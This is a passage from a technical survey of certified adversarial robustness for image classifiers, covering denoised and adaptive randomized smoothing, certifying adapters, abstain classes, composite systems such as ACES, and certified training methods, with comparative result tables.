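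A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues run it once and use its first estimate of the clean image. This is faster and turned out to be more accurate. The one-step estimate is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The usual procedure adds fresh noise at each step, which destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with invented detail, so the final image looks sharper but may show a different object.

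The classifier used for ImageNet has 88.6% clean accuracy, and the one used for CIFAR-10 has 97.9%. The columns headed "lost" give the difference in percentage points.

| σ | ImageNet, clean | Lost | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | CIFAR-10, clean | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 5.8 | 71.1% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 9.8 |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 11.5 | 67.8% | 54.3% | 77.0% | 20.9 |
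| 1.00 | 60.0% | 28.6 | 50.0% | 42.0% | 49.5% | 48.4 |

The same σ lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, probably because an ImageNet photograph spreads each object over far more pixels, so a denoiser can average away more of the noise.

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result, but at radius 3.0 the system certified only 13.1%, about ten points below the best. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is heavy, the denoiser adds objects that were not in the original image. The number of noisy copies may also matter. They used 10,000 on ImageNet, so certifying radius 3.0 at σ = 1.0 requires that at most three copies (0.03%) be classified differently from the rest. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the limit would be about 100 (0.1%).

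### In what sense it is free

The robustness is free in the sense that building this system requires no new training. Both networks are publicly available to download, and one diffusion model works for every noise level, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each. The two networks still cost money to train originally, and there may be no suitable diffusion model to download for an unusual kind of image.

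The classifiers had also been trained on more data than those in competing methods. The one for CIFAR-10 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. To measure the effect, Carlini and colleagues substituted a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. Fine-tuning the substitute on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%. The extra data is therefore not essential, but without it the system needs fine-tuning to reach the same accuracy.

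The biggest drawback is the computation required. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier together process 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set of 10,000 images would take two weeks. For ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists 25.6 minutes per image with the diffusion denoiser and 3.0 minutes with ordinary smoothing. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) avoids the separate denoiser by training a single network to represent noisy and clean images consistently, and reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation diffusion requires.

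And of course the system loses clean accuracy.

### Defences that look at the image more than once

The certification argument for denoised smoothing assumes that everything after the noise is added depends only on the noisy copy. A system that uses the received image again, even with fresh noise, violates this assumption. Averaging two copies with independent noise of level σ reduces the noise to σ/√2, which gives the system more information about the image than the theorem assumes.

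Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, the method of Lyu and colleagues, accounts for all the looks together. If step i sees the image through Gaussian noise of level σᵢ, the whole sequence has the certificate of a single look at the level σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₖ².

For certification, two noisy observations of the input at σ = 0.71 are equivalent to one at σ = 0.5. Letting later observations depend on earlier ones does not reduce the certified radius, because the differential-privacy proof gives the same formula as for observations fixed in advance and averaged.

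Lyu and colleagues use this freedom to defend against l-infinity perturbations. A network takes a first noisy copy of the image and predicts a mask, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel value. They multiply the image by the mask, then add noise to make the second copy. An l-infinity change of size r in d pixel values can have an l2 length of r√d, but if the mask keeps a quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero, the length is at most half of that. The second copy then needs only half the noise for the same guarantee. Masking doesn't help against an l2 attacker, who can put the whole perturbation where the mask is 1.

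The gain from the adaptive mask depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. When Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images into backgrounds with nine times as many pixels, clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 69.8% with the mask and 56.6% with ordinary smoothing. On the original images, the two methods scored 64.0% and 63.6%. On the task of telling whether a mouth is slightly open in a face photograph, the mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% for l-infinity perturbations of size 0.004. On ImageNet, the largest gain in certified accuracy was 1.6 points, for perturbations of size 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. The extra step roughly doubles the time per CIFAR-10 image, from 12 to 26 seconds.

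Most of these systems train the mask and the classifier together. For ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues also tried training only the mask, using a fixed classifier already trained to handle noise. The mask made little difference to clean accuracy, which went from 66.5% to 67.4% at σ = 0.25 and from 57.2% to 56.0% at σ = 0.5.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same accounting to a diffusion model that denoises in 20 steps, starting from pure noise. At each step, the model predicts a clean image, and the system shifts that prediction slightly towards the received image, then adds fresh noise that hides part of what the shift revealed. The system tracks how much the steps have revealed in total and stops shifting when the budget runs out. The radius formula is then the usual one for the chosen σ.

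On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.5, the best version of the guided process for clean accuracy reached 60.0%, compared with 55.2% for the one-step method of Carlini and colleagues. At σ = 1.0 the two were nearly equal, at 70.0% and 69.6%. The guided process gives the classifier a more detailed image, but it may turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat. The added detail is worth that risk only when the one-step estimate is very blurry.

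### Certifying adapters

A denoiser repairs the image before the classifier sees it. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, instead repair the features that the classifier extracts. They freeze the pretrained feature extractor and train a small module, the adapter, which receives the same noisy image and adds a correction to the features. A linear layer, also trained, turns the corrected features into class scores:

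F(x) = head(features(x) + adapter(x)).

They then smooth all of F. The certificate holds as before, because F is just another base classifier. The adapter adds only about 0.3 million parameters to a large vision transformer's roughly 304 million. Unlike a denoiser, it requires access to the classifier's internals, so it would not work with a commercial service that returns only labels.

With a large transformer on ImageNet, Deng and colleagues certified 75.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 65.1% at radius 1.0, compared with 71.1% and 54.3% for the diffusion denoiser. Each adapter works well only at the noise level it was trained on. An adapter for a smaller transformer trained at σ = 0.25 had 75.8% accuracy at that level, 37.5% at σ = 0.5 and almost none at σ = 1.0. Combining three adapters gave 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at the three levels, each a few points below the matching single adapter.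 Deng and colleagues recommend the combination when the noise level is unknown. In smoothing the defender chooses the noise, so the main benefit is that one model can serve several levels.

Their CIFAR-10 results are hard to believe. With a vision transformer they report 92.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 35.5% for the fine-tuned diffusion system with the same architecture. A possible explanation is the resolution at which they add the noise, which they do not state. These transformers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image must be enlarged 7 times in each direction. If the noise is added after the enlargement, each original pixel gets 49 independent draws, which the network can average. Enlarging the image also makes a perturbation of the original 7 times longer, so a radius of 1.0 on the large image would correspond to about 0.14 on the original.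 Whatever the cause, the ImageNet results are a better guide to what adapters can do.

### Certifying a classifier in a pretrained latent space

One can also leave the noise out and certify a simple classifier that works on the features. Emmanouilidis and colleagues start from a frozen image encoder that had already had adversarial training, and train a few layers on top so that the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. They then fit a mean μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ to each class i, which together form a Gaussian mixture. A feature vector z gets the score

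−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of training images in class i, and the highest score wins. This is the textbook method called quadratic discriminant analysis.

The scores are quadratic in z, so one can calculate how far z can move before the winner changes. Let m be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. For a movement of length r, the lead over any rival falls by at most 2cr + λr², where c bounds the slope and λ the downward curvature. The class is therefore safe up to

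r = m/(c + √(c² + λm)).

Suppose two equally common classes have unit variance in every direction and centres 4 apart, and z lies on the line between the centres, 1 from its own. The scores differ by 9 − 1 = 8, c is 4 and λ is 0, so r = 8/(4 + 4) = 1, which is exactly the distance from z to the midpoint between the centres.

But an attacker changes the image, not the features. For the guarantee to carry back to the input, one needs a number L such that

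‖encoder(x′) − encoder(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖

for every image x′ in the region one wants to certify. If such an L holds up to distance B from x, the input radius is r/L or B, whichever is smaller. With r = 1, L = 5 and a large enough B, the certified radius is 0.2. The bound has to hold throughout the region, since a slope measured only at x says nothing about a steep place nearby. (The formula printed in the theorem multiplies only one of the two terms in the denominator by L, which would give 0.33 in this example. Its proof divides by L as a whole, which is correct on this point.)

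Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, a procedure that samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest one. An estimate from samples can be too low, so the radius reported for the image is not certified, even though the guarantee in the latent space is proven. Certifying the radius would require a sound upper bound on L, and such bounds are usually very loose for large encoders. Smoothing avoids this problem because it doesn't require L.

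The latent radius is correct for any z even if the features are not Gaussian, because the means and covariances fully determine the classifier. The Gaussian assumption is needed only to predict the average over many images. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the true distribution of features is within ε of the fitted mixture in Kullback–Leibler divergence, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than the mixture predicts, or 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02. This bound does not account for errors caused by using too small a value of L.

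They report 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, well above the fine-tuned diffusion system's 65.5%. The two certified figures do not measure the same thing, because the 78.2% relies on an estimated L and the 65.5% on votes with a confidence bound.

### Vision-language and language models

Denoised smoothing extends easily to classifiers built from vision-language models. CLIP, for example, can classify an image by comparing it with written class names, without training on that task. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) puts a text-to-image diffusion model in front of CLIP as the denoiser, and adapts the denoiser with a few synthetic images it generates. This gives CLIP certificates without real training data.

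A model that answers in free text is harder to smooth, because two noisy copies of an image rarely produce the same sentence, which leaves few matching answers to count. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) solves this by sorting the answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into the discrete actions of a robot. The smoothed model then takes a vote over these classes, and the certificate covers the class of the answer but not its wording. Because large models are slow to generate each answer, the paper also works out how the radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples.

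Words are discrete, so adding Gaussian noise to text makes no sense. *CluCERT* (2025) instead perturbs a prompt's wording and filters the variants by clustering them by meaning, which serves the same purpose as the denoiser. Its certificates bound changes to the prompt's words, so they are not comparable to an l2 radius for images.

### The accuracy cost falls on every input

The core network in ACES classifies images without added noise, so noise doesn't reduce accuracy on the images that the selector sends to it. A smoothed series design adds noise to every image, so it gives up accuracy even on images that it doesn't certify.

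Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from how it is measured. Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracy at radius zero as clean accuracy, so an image counts as wrong if its leading class has no provable majority. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report clean accuracy separately. For the same one-step method at σ = 1.0, they found 69.6% clean accuracy but only 62.0% certified accuracy at radius zero. A system that must always answer would therefore lose less clean accuracy than the table above suggests.

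Better denoising reduces the loss in clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 classifier fixed and varied the denoiser's training. At σ = 0.5, the classifier reached 60.1% clean accuracy with a denoiser trained on that noise level alone and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of levels. A multi-step procedure that adds no fresh noise also helped, most at σ = 1.0 with the weaker classifier, where it raised clean accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%. But it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy instead of once.

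Training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors also helps. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that produces denoised images that especially confuse the classifier, then fine-tune it on those images. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this gave 79% clean accuracy and 64% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 76% and 59% after fine-tuning on random noise, and 73% and 54% without fine-tuning. They tested on only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. On CIFAR-10, their best system for radius 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 75.2%. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware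 Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, does nearly the opposite, using the classifier's confidence to leave out denoised images that no longer show the right object.

The evidence for larger classifiers is less clear. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the larger classifier lost 20.9 points at σ = 0.5 and the smaller one lost 29.4, but the larger one had also been trained on more data. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on images that had been heavily noised and then passed through a diffusion denoiser.

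| Encoder | Clean accuracy | After heavy noise and denoising | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.9% | 80.6% | 14.3 |
| Base | 97.0% | 82.4% | 14.6 |
| Large | 97.5% | 83.5% | 14.0 |

The large encoder is more accurate after denoising mainly because it was more accurate to begin with. These figures come from denoised images without a majority vote, so they are not certified, and a vote might change the accuracy losses. Performance also fell on other tasks. With the large encoder, the error in estimating depth from a photograph rose by 57%. Light noise barely reduced performance but gave little protection, and one of the attacks reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%.

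## What happens to inputs without a certificate

At one setting, the ACES composite of Horváth and colleagues classifies 80% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and 28% of the images have both a correct prediction and a certificate at l2 radius 1.0. The other 72% have no such guarantee of a correct answer. The composite misclassifies some of them without any attack, and an attacker may be able to change its answer on the rest.

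How much a missing certificate matters depends on what the system does next. It can answer anyway, as ACES does when the selector picks the core network. It can also abstain or pass the image to a slower fallback, such as a person.

Suppose 31 of 100 images have a certificate at radius 1.0, and 28 of those predictions are right. The other 3 can be wrong because a certificate doesn't depend on the true label. The composite is also right on 52 of the other 69 images. The person in the last row is right 95% of the time, and small perturbations don't affect them. The attacker moves each image by less than 1.0.

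| Without a certificate, the system | Right, no attack | Wrong, no attack | No answer, no attack | Most wrong answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers anyway | 80 | 20 | 0 | 72 |
| Abstains | 28 | 3 | 69 | 20 |
| Asks a person | 94 | 6 | 0 | 24 |

If the system always answers, only the 28 images are safe. If it answers only when the received image has a certificate of radius 1.0, that certificate also covers the original, so the attacker can cause wrong answers only on the 20 images that the composite misclassifies anyway. The person may make four more mistakes on the other 80.

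Clean accuracy means something different in each row. For the abstaining system, it is 28% if refusals count as errors and 90% if only answered inputs count. The 90% is misleading unless it is reported with the 69 refusals. With a person as the fallback, clean accuracy is 94%, but the person supplies most of the correct answers.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write the average cost per input as

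c_model + a·c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs without a certificate. A network takes milliseconds and a person at least seconds, so at a = 0.69 nearly all the cost is the person's. (Smoothing can reverse this. ACES took nearly three minutes per ImageNet image, and most people can name the object faster than that.) A cheaper fallback is a simpler model that is less accurate but more robust. ACE and ACES do the opposite, since their core network is more accurate and less robust.

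### What a certificate says in use

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images. In deployment, the system computes the certificate at the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate covers the original image only if the attacker changed it by less than the certified radius.

Suppose a system certifies "cat" up to radius 1.2 on a photograph of a cat. An attacker moves the image by 3.0, well into the region where the system predicts "dog", and the system certifies "dog" there up to radius 0.8. Both certificates are true, but the user sees only the second and can't tell from it how far the image has moved. It guarantees only that the system would also predict "dog" for the original if the image has moved by less than 0.8.

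An attacker can also remove an image's certificate. Under randomized smoothing, moving an image by a distance d lowers its certified radius by at most d, ignoring sampling error. So if a system answers only when the certified radius is at least 1.0, an image needs a clean radius of at least 2.0 to guarantee an answer after an attack of size 1.0. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* requires this same doubled radius. In the ACES model above, with σ = 0.5, sampling limits the radius to about 1.9, so no image reaches 2.0. If that model abstained on inputs without a certificate, it might answer nothing under attack, although its certified accuracy is 28%. A version with σ = 1.0 certifies 19% of images at radius 1.0 and 13% at radius 2.0, so it would still answer correctly on at least 13% of images under attack.

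Certified accuracy is also an average over test images, but an attacker can choose which image to start from. Someone who wants to get any one forbidden picture past a filter can try several and start from one that the selector sends to the core network, so the 28% offers no protection against this attacker.

### An abstain class

A network can also learn when to abstain. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) adds an abstain class to the network's outputs and extends interval bound propagation (IBP) to cover it. Only the true class counts as correct on a clean image, but abstaining also counts as correct on a perturbed one, so the verifier only has to show that no wrong class can get the highest score.

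Write z_y, z_a and z_k for the scores of the true class, the abstain class and a wrong class. The condition, as Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) state it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, is

max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0 for every x′ in B(x) and every wrong class k.

Class k is ruled out if, at every point, at least one of y and a scores higher than k. Suppose z_y − z_k = 0.5 + s and z_a − z_k = 0.2 − s, where s is a hidden neuron with bounds [−1, 1]. Checking each difference separately fails, because they can fall to −0.5 and −0.8. But their average is 0.35 for any s, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average, so one difference is always positive and k cannot have the highest score. In general, the verifier searches for the weighted average of the two differences with the highest lower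 bound.

On CIFAR-10 at l-infinity size 8/255, the abstain-class network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 44.4% clean accuracy, and on at least 36.4% of images it provably either predicted the right class or abstained. Baharlouei and colleagues report 49.5% clean accuracy and 34.8% accuracy under attack for an IBP network without an abstain class. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the abstain class raised robust accuracy by at least 1.6 points, counting abstentions as correct, and lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points.

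Because of this leniency, the same method has a lower error under attack (4.15%) than on clean images (4.74%) for handwritten digits at size 0.4. This would be impossible for an ordinary classifier, since the attacker can leave the image unchanged, but here abstaining on an unchanged image counts as an error only in the clean figure. A network that always abstained would have 100% clean error and no error under attack, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

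Baharlouei and colleagues use several abstain classes, since one may not cover all the perturbed images. Without a penalty on idle classes, the network tends to use only a few of them, and a network with ten abstain classes did worse than a network with one. With the penalty, certified performance on CIFAR-10 improved by more than 5% over a single abstain class.

### Why abstaining gains so little

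It may seem much easier to notice an attack than to see through it. Tramèr (2021) shows that it is nearly as hard. Suppose a classifier with an abstain option accepts a clean image x and gets it right, and no perturbation up to size ε makes it give a wrong class. One can turn it into an ordinary classifier that is right on x under every perturbation up to ε/2:

1. Take the received image x′ and search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the classifier accepts. There is at least one, because x itself is that close.
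2. Return the class of the image found. It lies within ε of x, so its class must be right.

The search could take far too long for this classifier to be practical, but the construction is a useful check on claims about detectors. Tramèr found that the claimed results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied an ordinary classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The abstain-class results pass this check easily. Sheikholeslami and colleagues certify 32.1% at size 16/255, which implies at most 32.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, below the 34.8% that the IBP network kept under attack.

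The reverse also holds, at least for two classes. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) start from an ordinary classifier and abstain on every input within ε/2 of its decision boundary. They prove that the error under perturbations of size ε, not counting refusals of perturbed inputs, is then no higher than the original classifier's error under perturbations of size ε/2. So abstaining roughly doubles the perturbation size a classifier can handle, if those refusals don't count as errors.

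Refusals of perturbed inputs often aren't counted as errors. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) penalise abstention only on clean inputs, arguing that an uncertain self-driving car can stop or ask a human to take over rather than act on a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues reply that a car also needs a human when it refuses a barely altered speed-limit sign. They tested a digit classifier that refused only 1.8% of clean images and scored 75.5% at l-infinity size 0.4 when refusals of perturbed images weren't counted as errors. For 99.3% of the test images, it refused at least one perturbed version of size 0.02 or less.

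They propose counting a refusal as an error when the perturbation is small, and varying the limit on "small" from zero to the full ε. Refusing more inputs near the boundary helps against large perturbations but also leads to more refusals of inputs with small ones. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, find a similar conflict between robustness and clean performance in a two-class problem, no matter which region is chosen for abstaining.

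### The unprotected core network

ACES gets its 80% clean accuracy largely from an unprotected core network. Attacks usually destroy most of an ordinary network's accuracy, so the 80% figure is very weak evidence of how ACES performs under attack. Two composites could both have 80% clean and 28% certified accuracy while one had a true robust accuracy of 30% and the other 70%.

A more robust core network would help, even without certificates. The eth-sri instructions for ACE are to train the core network on attacked images. This seems a good tradeoff for a composite that answers every input, since such training reduced the clean accuracy of Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by less than 3 points for l-infinity perturbations of size 2/255.

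To find out what a composite's uncertified answers are worth, one has to attack the whole system. A reasonable test would run these attacks on each image without a certificate:

- Search for one perturbation that both sends the image to the core network and makes that network wrong. The selector's output of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the attack should use the score or entropy behind it. If the selector is smoothed, the attack should average over the noise.
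- Search for a perturbation that makes the certification network wrong while the selector still chooses it.
- Attack the core network alone and run the result through the full system. This can reveal a weakness that a joint attack misses, as it did for the mixture of experts with ordinary training.

An image counts as robust only if the complete system, with its real threshold, withstands all of the attacks. Attacking the certified images too is an easy way to check for bugs, since no attack inside the certified radius should succeed. Results for certified and uncertified images should be reported separately, because combined results can hide a weak core network when the certification network is strong.

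### Overloading the fallback

If people handle the inputs without certificates, an attacker can do damage without causing any wrong answers. Lorenz and colleagues study an attacker who tampers with training so that certification fails whenever an image carries a certain mark, which in their tests is a small white patch. The network behaves normally on unmarked images, so evaluating it before deployment reveals no problem.

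In one version, the attacker supplies the trained network. The training rewards accuracy and tight bounds on ordinary images, and loose bounds on marked ones. For handwritten digits and l-infinity perturbations of size 0.05, the resulting network had certificates for 94.1% of unmarked images, compared with 94.8% for an untampered network, and for 0.0% of marked images. It still classified 98.6% of the marked images correctly, so checking accuracy alone would not have exposed the tampering.

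In the other version, the attacker only adds some marked and mislabelled images to the victim's training data. With ordinary training, adding 1% lowered the share of marked images with a certificate at size 0.02 from 88.3% to 3.5% in one experiment and to 15.6% in another. For a network with certified training, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8% on traffic signs at size 0.005.

At 0.05, the largest size on digits, 93.6% of marked images still had a certificate after certified training, despite the added images. But the five networks averaged 8.8% accuracy on marked images, so more than half of those certificates must have been for the wrong digit. These certificates are still valid, because the white patch is a much larger change than the threat model allows.

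Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends the uncertain ones to reviewers. Suppose the store receives 10,000 apps a day, certifies 94% of them and has enough reviewers to check 1,000. The reviewers normally get 600. If the attacker gets the mark into a code library that 500 of the apps use, the reviewers get about 1,070 and fall behind.

Two existing tools for finding tampered networks did not detect these, because they look for signs that the network favours a particular class and this attack has no target class. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised certification of marked digits from 15.6% to only 38.0%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle every input, and ask for guarantees on how often an attacker can force an abstention. The doubled radius gives such a guarantee against perturbations,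 but not against tampered training.

These experiments used single networks. In a composite like ACE, similar tampering with the selector could send marked inputs to the core network. No queue would build up, but the attacker would get answers without a robustness guarantee.

### The case for answering anyway

One argument for a composite like that of Müller and colleagues is that it never certifies less than its core network alone, because an ordinary core can certify almost nothing. The argument is weaker for a core trained on attacked images, which may be robust on many inputs without a proof. If an attacker can get such an input routed to a certification network that misclassifies it, the composite is less robust on that input than its core.

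A composite can also mark which of its answers have certificates, so a bank could accept certified readings of cheques automatically and check the others by hand. This works only if users treat the two kinds of answer differently, and a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack when many clean images also lack one. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of incoming images and none of those gets a certificate. If 69% of clean images also lack one, only 1.4% of the images without a certificate have been attacked. If the system certified 95% of clean images, the share would be 17%.

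Publishing certificates is also risky. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Et Tu Certifications* that attackers can use the certificates to find smaller perturbations that change the prediction.

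## How composites compare with interval bounds or smoothing alone

A composite is worth the added complexity only if it reaches a combination of clean and certified accuracy that a single certified network cannot. Either figure alone is not enough to judge a composite, because the core network already has excellent clean accuracy and the certification network already has at least as many certificates as the composite. A comparison therefore needs both figures for each system, measured at the same setting of that system. One system clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both figures and better on at least one.

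### What has to match

A fair comparison requires both systems to use the same data set, norm and perturbation size, and preferably the same training data, model size and verifier. Tuning can also change a result more than a new method does. When Mao and colleagues retrained published methods in one code base, the certified accuracy of plain interval bound propagation (IBP) on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity size 2/255 rose from 52.9% to 56.0%. In the published figures for handwritten digits at size 0.3, IBP made 8% more certified errors than the best newer method, but after retuning it made only 2.5% more.

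The verifier also affects the result. On CIFAR-10 at size 2/255, the best certified network of Mao and colleagues has 64.4% certified accuracy and 67.7% accuracy under attack. A better verifier could add up to 3.3 points for the same network, which is more than the gap between the leading methods. Comparisons between smoothed networks also need to use the same radius formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that the two-class formula helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes.

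Accuracy figures also don't include running time. A network with deterministic certificates classifies an image in one pass and is slow only when computing the proof, whereas a smoothed network needs many passes even to classify.

A certificate in one norm can sometimes be converted into a useful one in another. The l2 length of a change is at most √d times its l-infinity size, where d is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10 this gives the l2 radii mentioned earlier, 0.43 for size 2/255 and 1.74 for size 8/255, so an l2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers every l-infinity change of size 2/255. The reverse conversion is nearly useless because an l2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value. An l-infinity certificate of size 2/255 therefore guarantees an l2 radius of only 2/255, about 0.008.

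### A router that ignores the image

The simplest composite tosses a coin. For each image, it uses the certification network with probability q and the core network otherwise, whatever the image shows. An attacker who changes the pixels cannot change the coin, so the route needs no proof. On average,

clean accuracy = q·A_C + (1 − q)·A_K,

certified accuracy = q·V_C,

where A_C and A_K are the two networks' clean accuracies on all test images and V_C is the certification network's certified accuracy. Varying q gives every point on a straight line between the two networks. A selector is useful only if its composite lies above that line.

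In Horváth and colleagues' main ImageNet experiment, the core network has 83.4% clean accuracy and no certificates. The smoothed certification network has 57.2% clean accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0. Choosing randomly between the two networks gives 80.0% clean accuracy if the probability of using the certification network is (83.4 − 80.0)/(83.4 − 57.2) = 0.13, which gives 0.13 × 42.2% = 5.5% certified accuracy.

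| Clean accuracy | Certified by ACES | Certified by the coin | Gain from the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 28.2% | 5.5% | 22.7 |
| 75.4% | 35.8% | 12.9% | 22.9 |
| 68.8% | 39.2% | 23.5% | 15.7 |

The selector clearly helps, most of all at high clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with certificates at radius 0.5, ACES has 35.8% certified accuracy at 90.4% clean accuracy. Choosing randomly between the same two networks would give 17.4% certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

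The line depends on the networks at its ends, so a composite can be well above the line for its own components but below the line for better ones. In that case, upgrading the components would help more than the selector does.

### Losses between attacks and interval bounds

For l-infinity perturbations, the natural alternative to a composite is a single network trained for certified robustness. The best of these networks are no longer trained on interval bounds alone.

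The worst-case loss over all permitted perturbations lies between two values that are easy to compute. The loss on an attacked image is a lower bound, because a better attack might find a higher one. The loss on IBP's worst score vector is an upper bound. Adversarial training minimises the attack loss, and the original form of IBP training minimises the interval loss. Three newer methods train on something in between:

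- SABR runs an attack, places a small box around the image it finds, and applies IBP to that box instead of the full threat model.
- MTL-IBP uses (1 − α) times the attack loss plus α times the interval loss.
- CC-IBP blends the scores before it computes a loss. For each wrong class, it takes the true class's lead on the attacked image and IBP's lower bound on that lead, averages them with weights 1 − α and α, and computes a single loss from the result.

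A two-class example shows how MTL-IBP and CC-IBP differ. Suppose the true class leads by 2 on the attacked image, but IBP can only prove that the lead is at least −8. The attack loss is 0.13 and the interval loss is 8.00. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.91. CC-IBP blends the leads instead, giving 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 and a loss of 0.31. The gradient that tightens the bound is nearly four times as large in MTL-IBP, because CC-IBP's gradient shrinks once the blended lead is positive.

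The best value of α depends strongly on the perturbation size. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses α = 0.01 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. With α = 0.01, training is almost the same as adversarial training, which explains why the networks trained at 2/255 lose much less clean accuracy than plain IBP networks.

The blended losses are not upper bounds on the worst case, so the certificates have to come from a stronger verifier after training. Such verifiers use branch and bound. They pick a neuron whose sign is uncertain and bound the positive and negative cases separately. They keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample, or reach the time limit, which De Palma sets at 600 seconds per image.

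De Palma also trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. The resulting method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the network's last hidden layer differs from the teacher's. The penalty covers both the values on the attacked image and their interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a simpler scheme called AD-CERT, which trains the network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. A separate IBP loss tightens the bounds.

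### ACE beside single networks

Each entry below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and downscaled ImageNet has 1,000, both with 64 by 64 pixel images. The IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP figures come from Mao and colleagues. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, and the AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from Melis and colleagues.

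| System | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 | – |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 | – |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 | – |
| CC-IBP | 79.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 26.5 | 26.4 / 13.6 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 28.6 / 14.1 |
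| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | – |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 | – |
| ACE (2021) | 90.1 / 27.5 | – | – | – |

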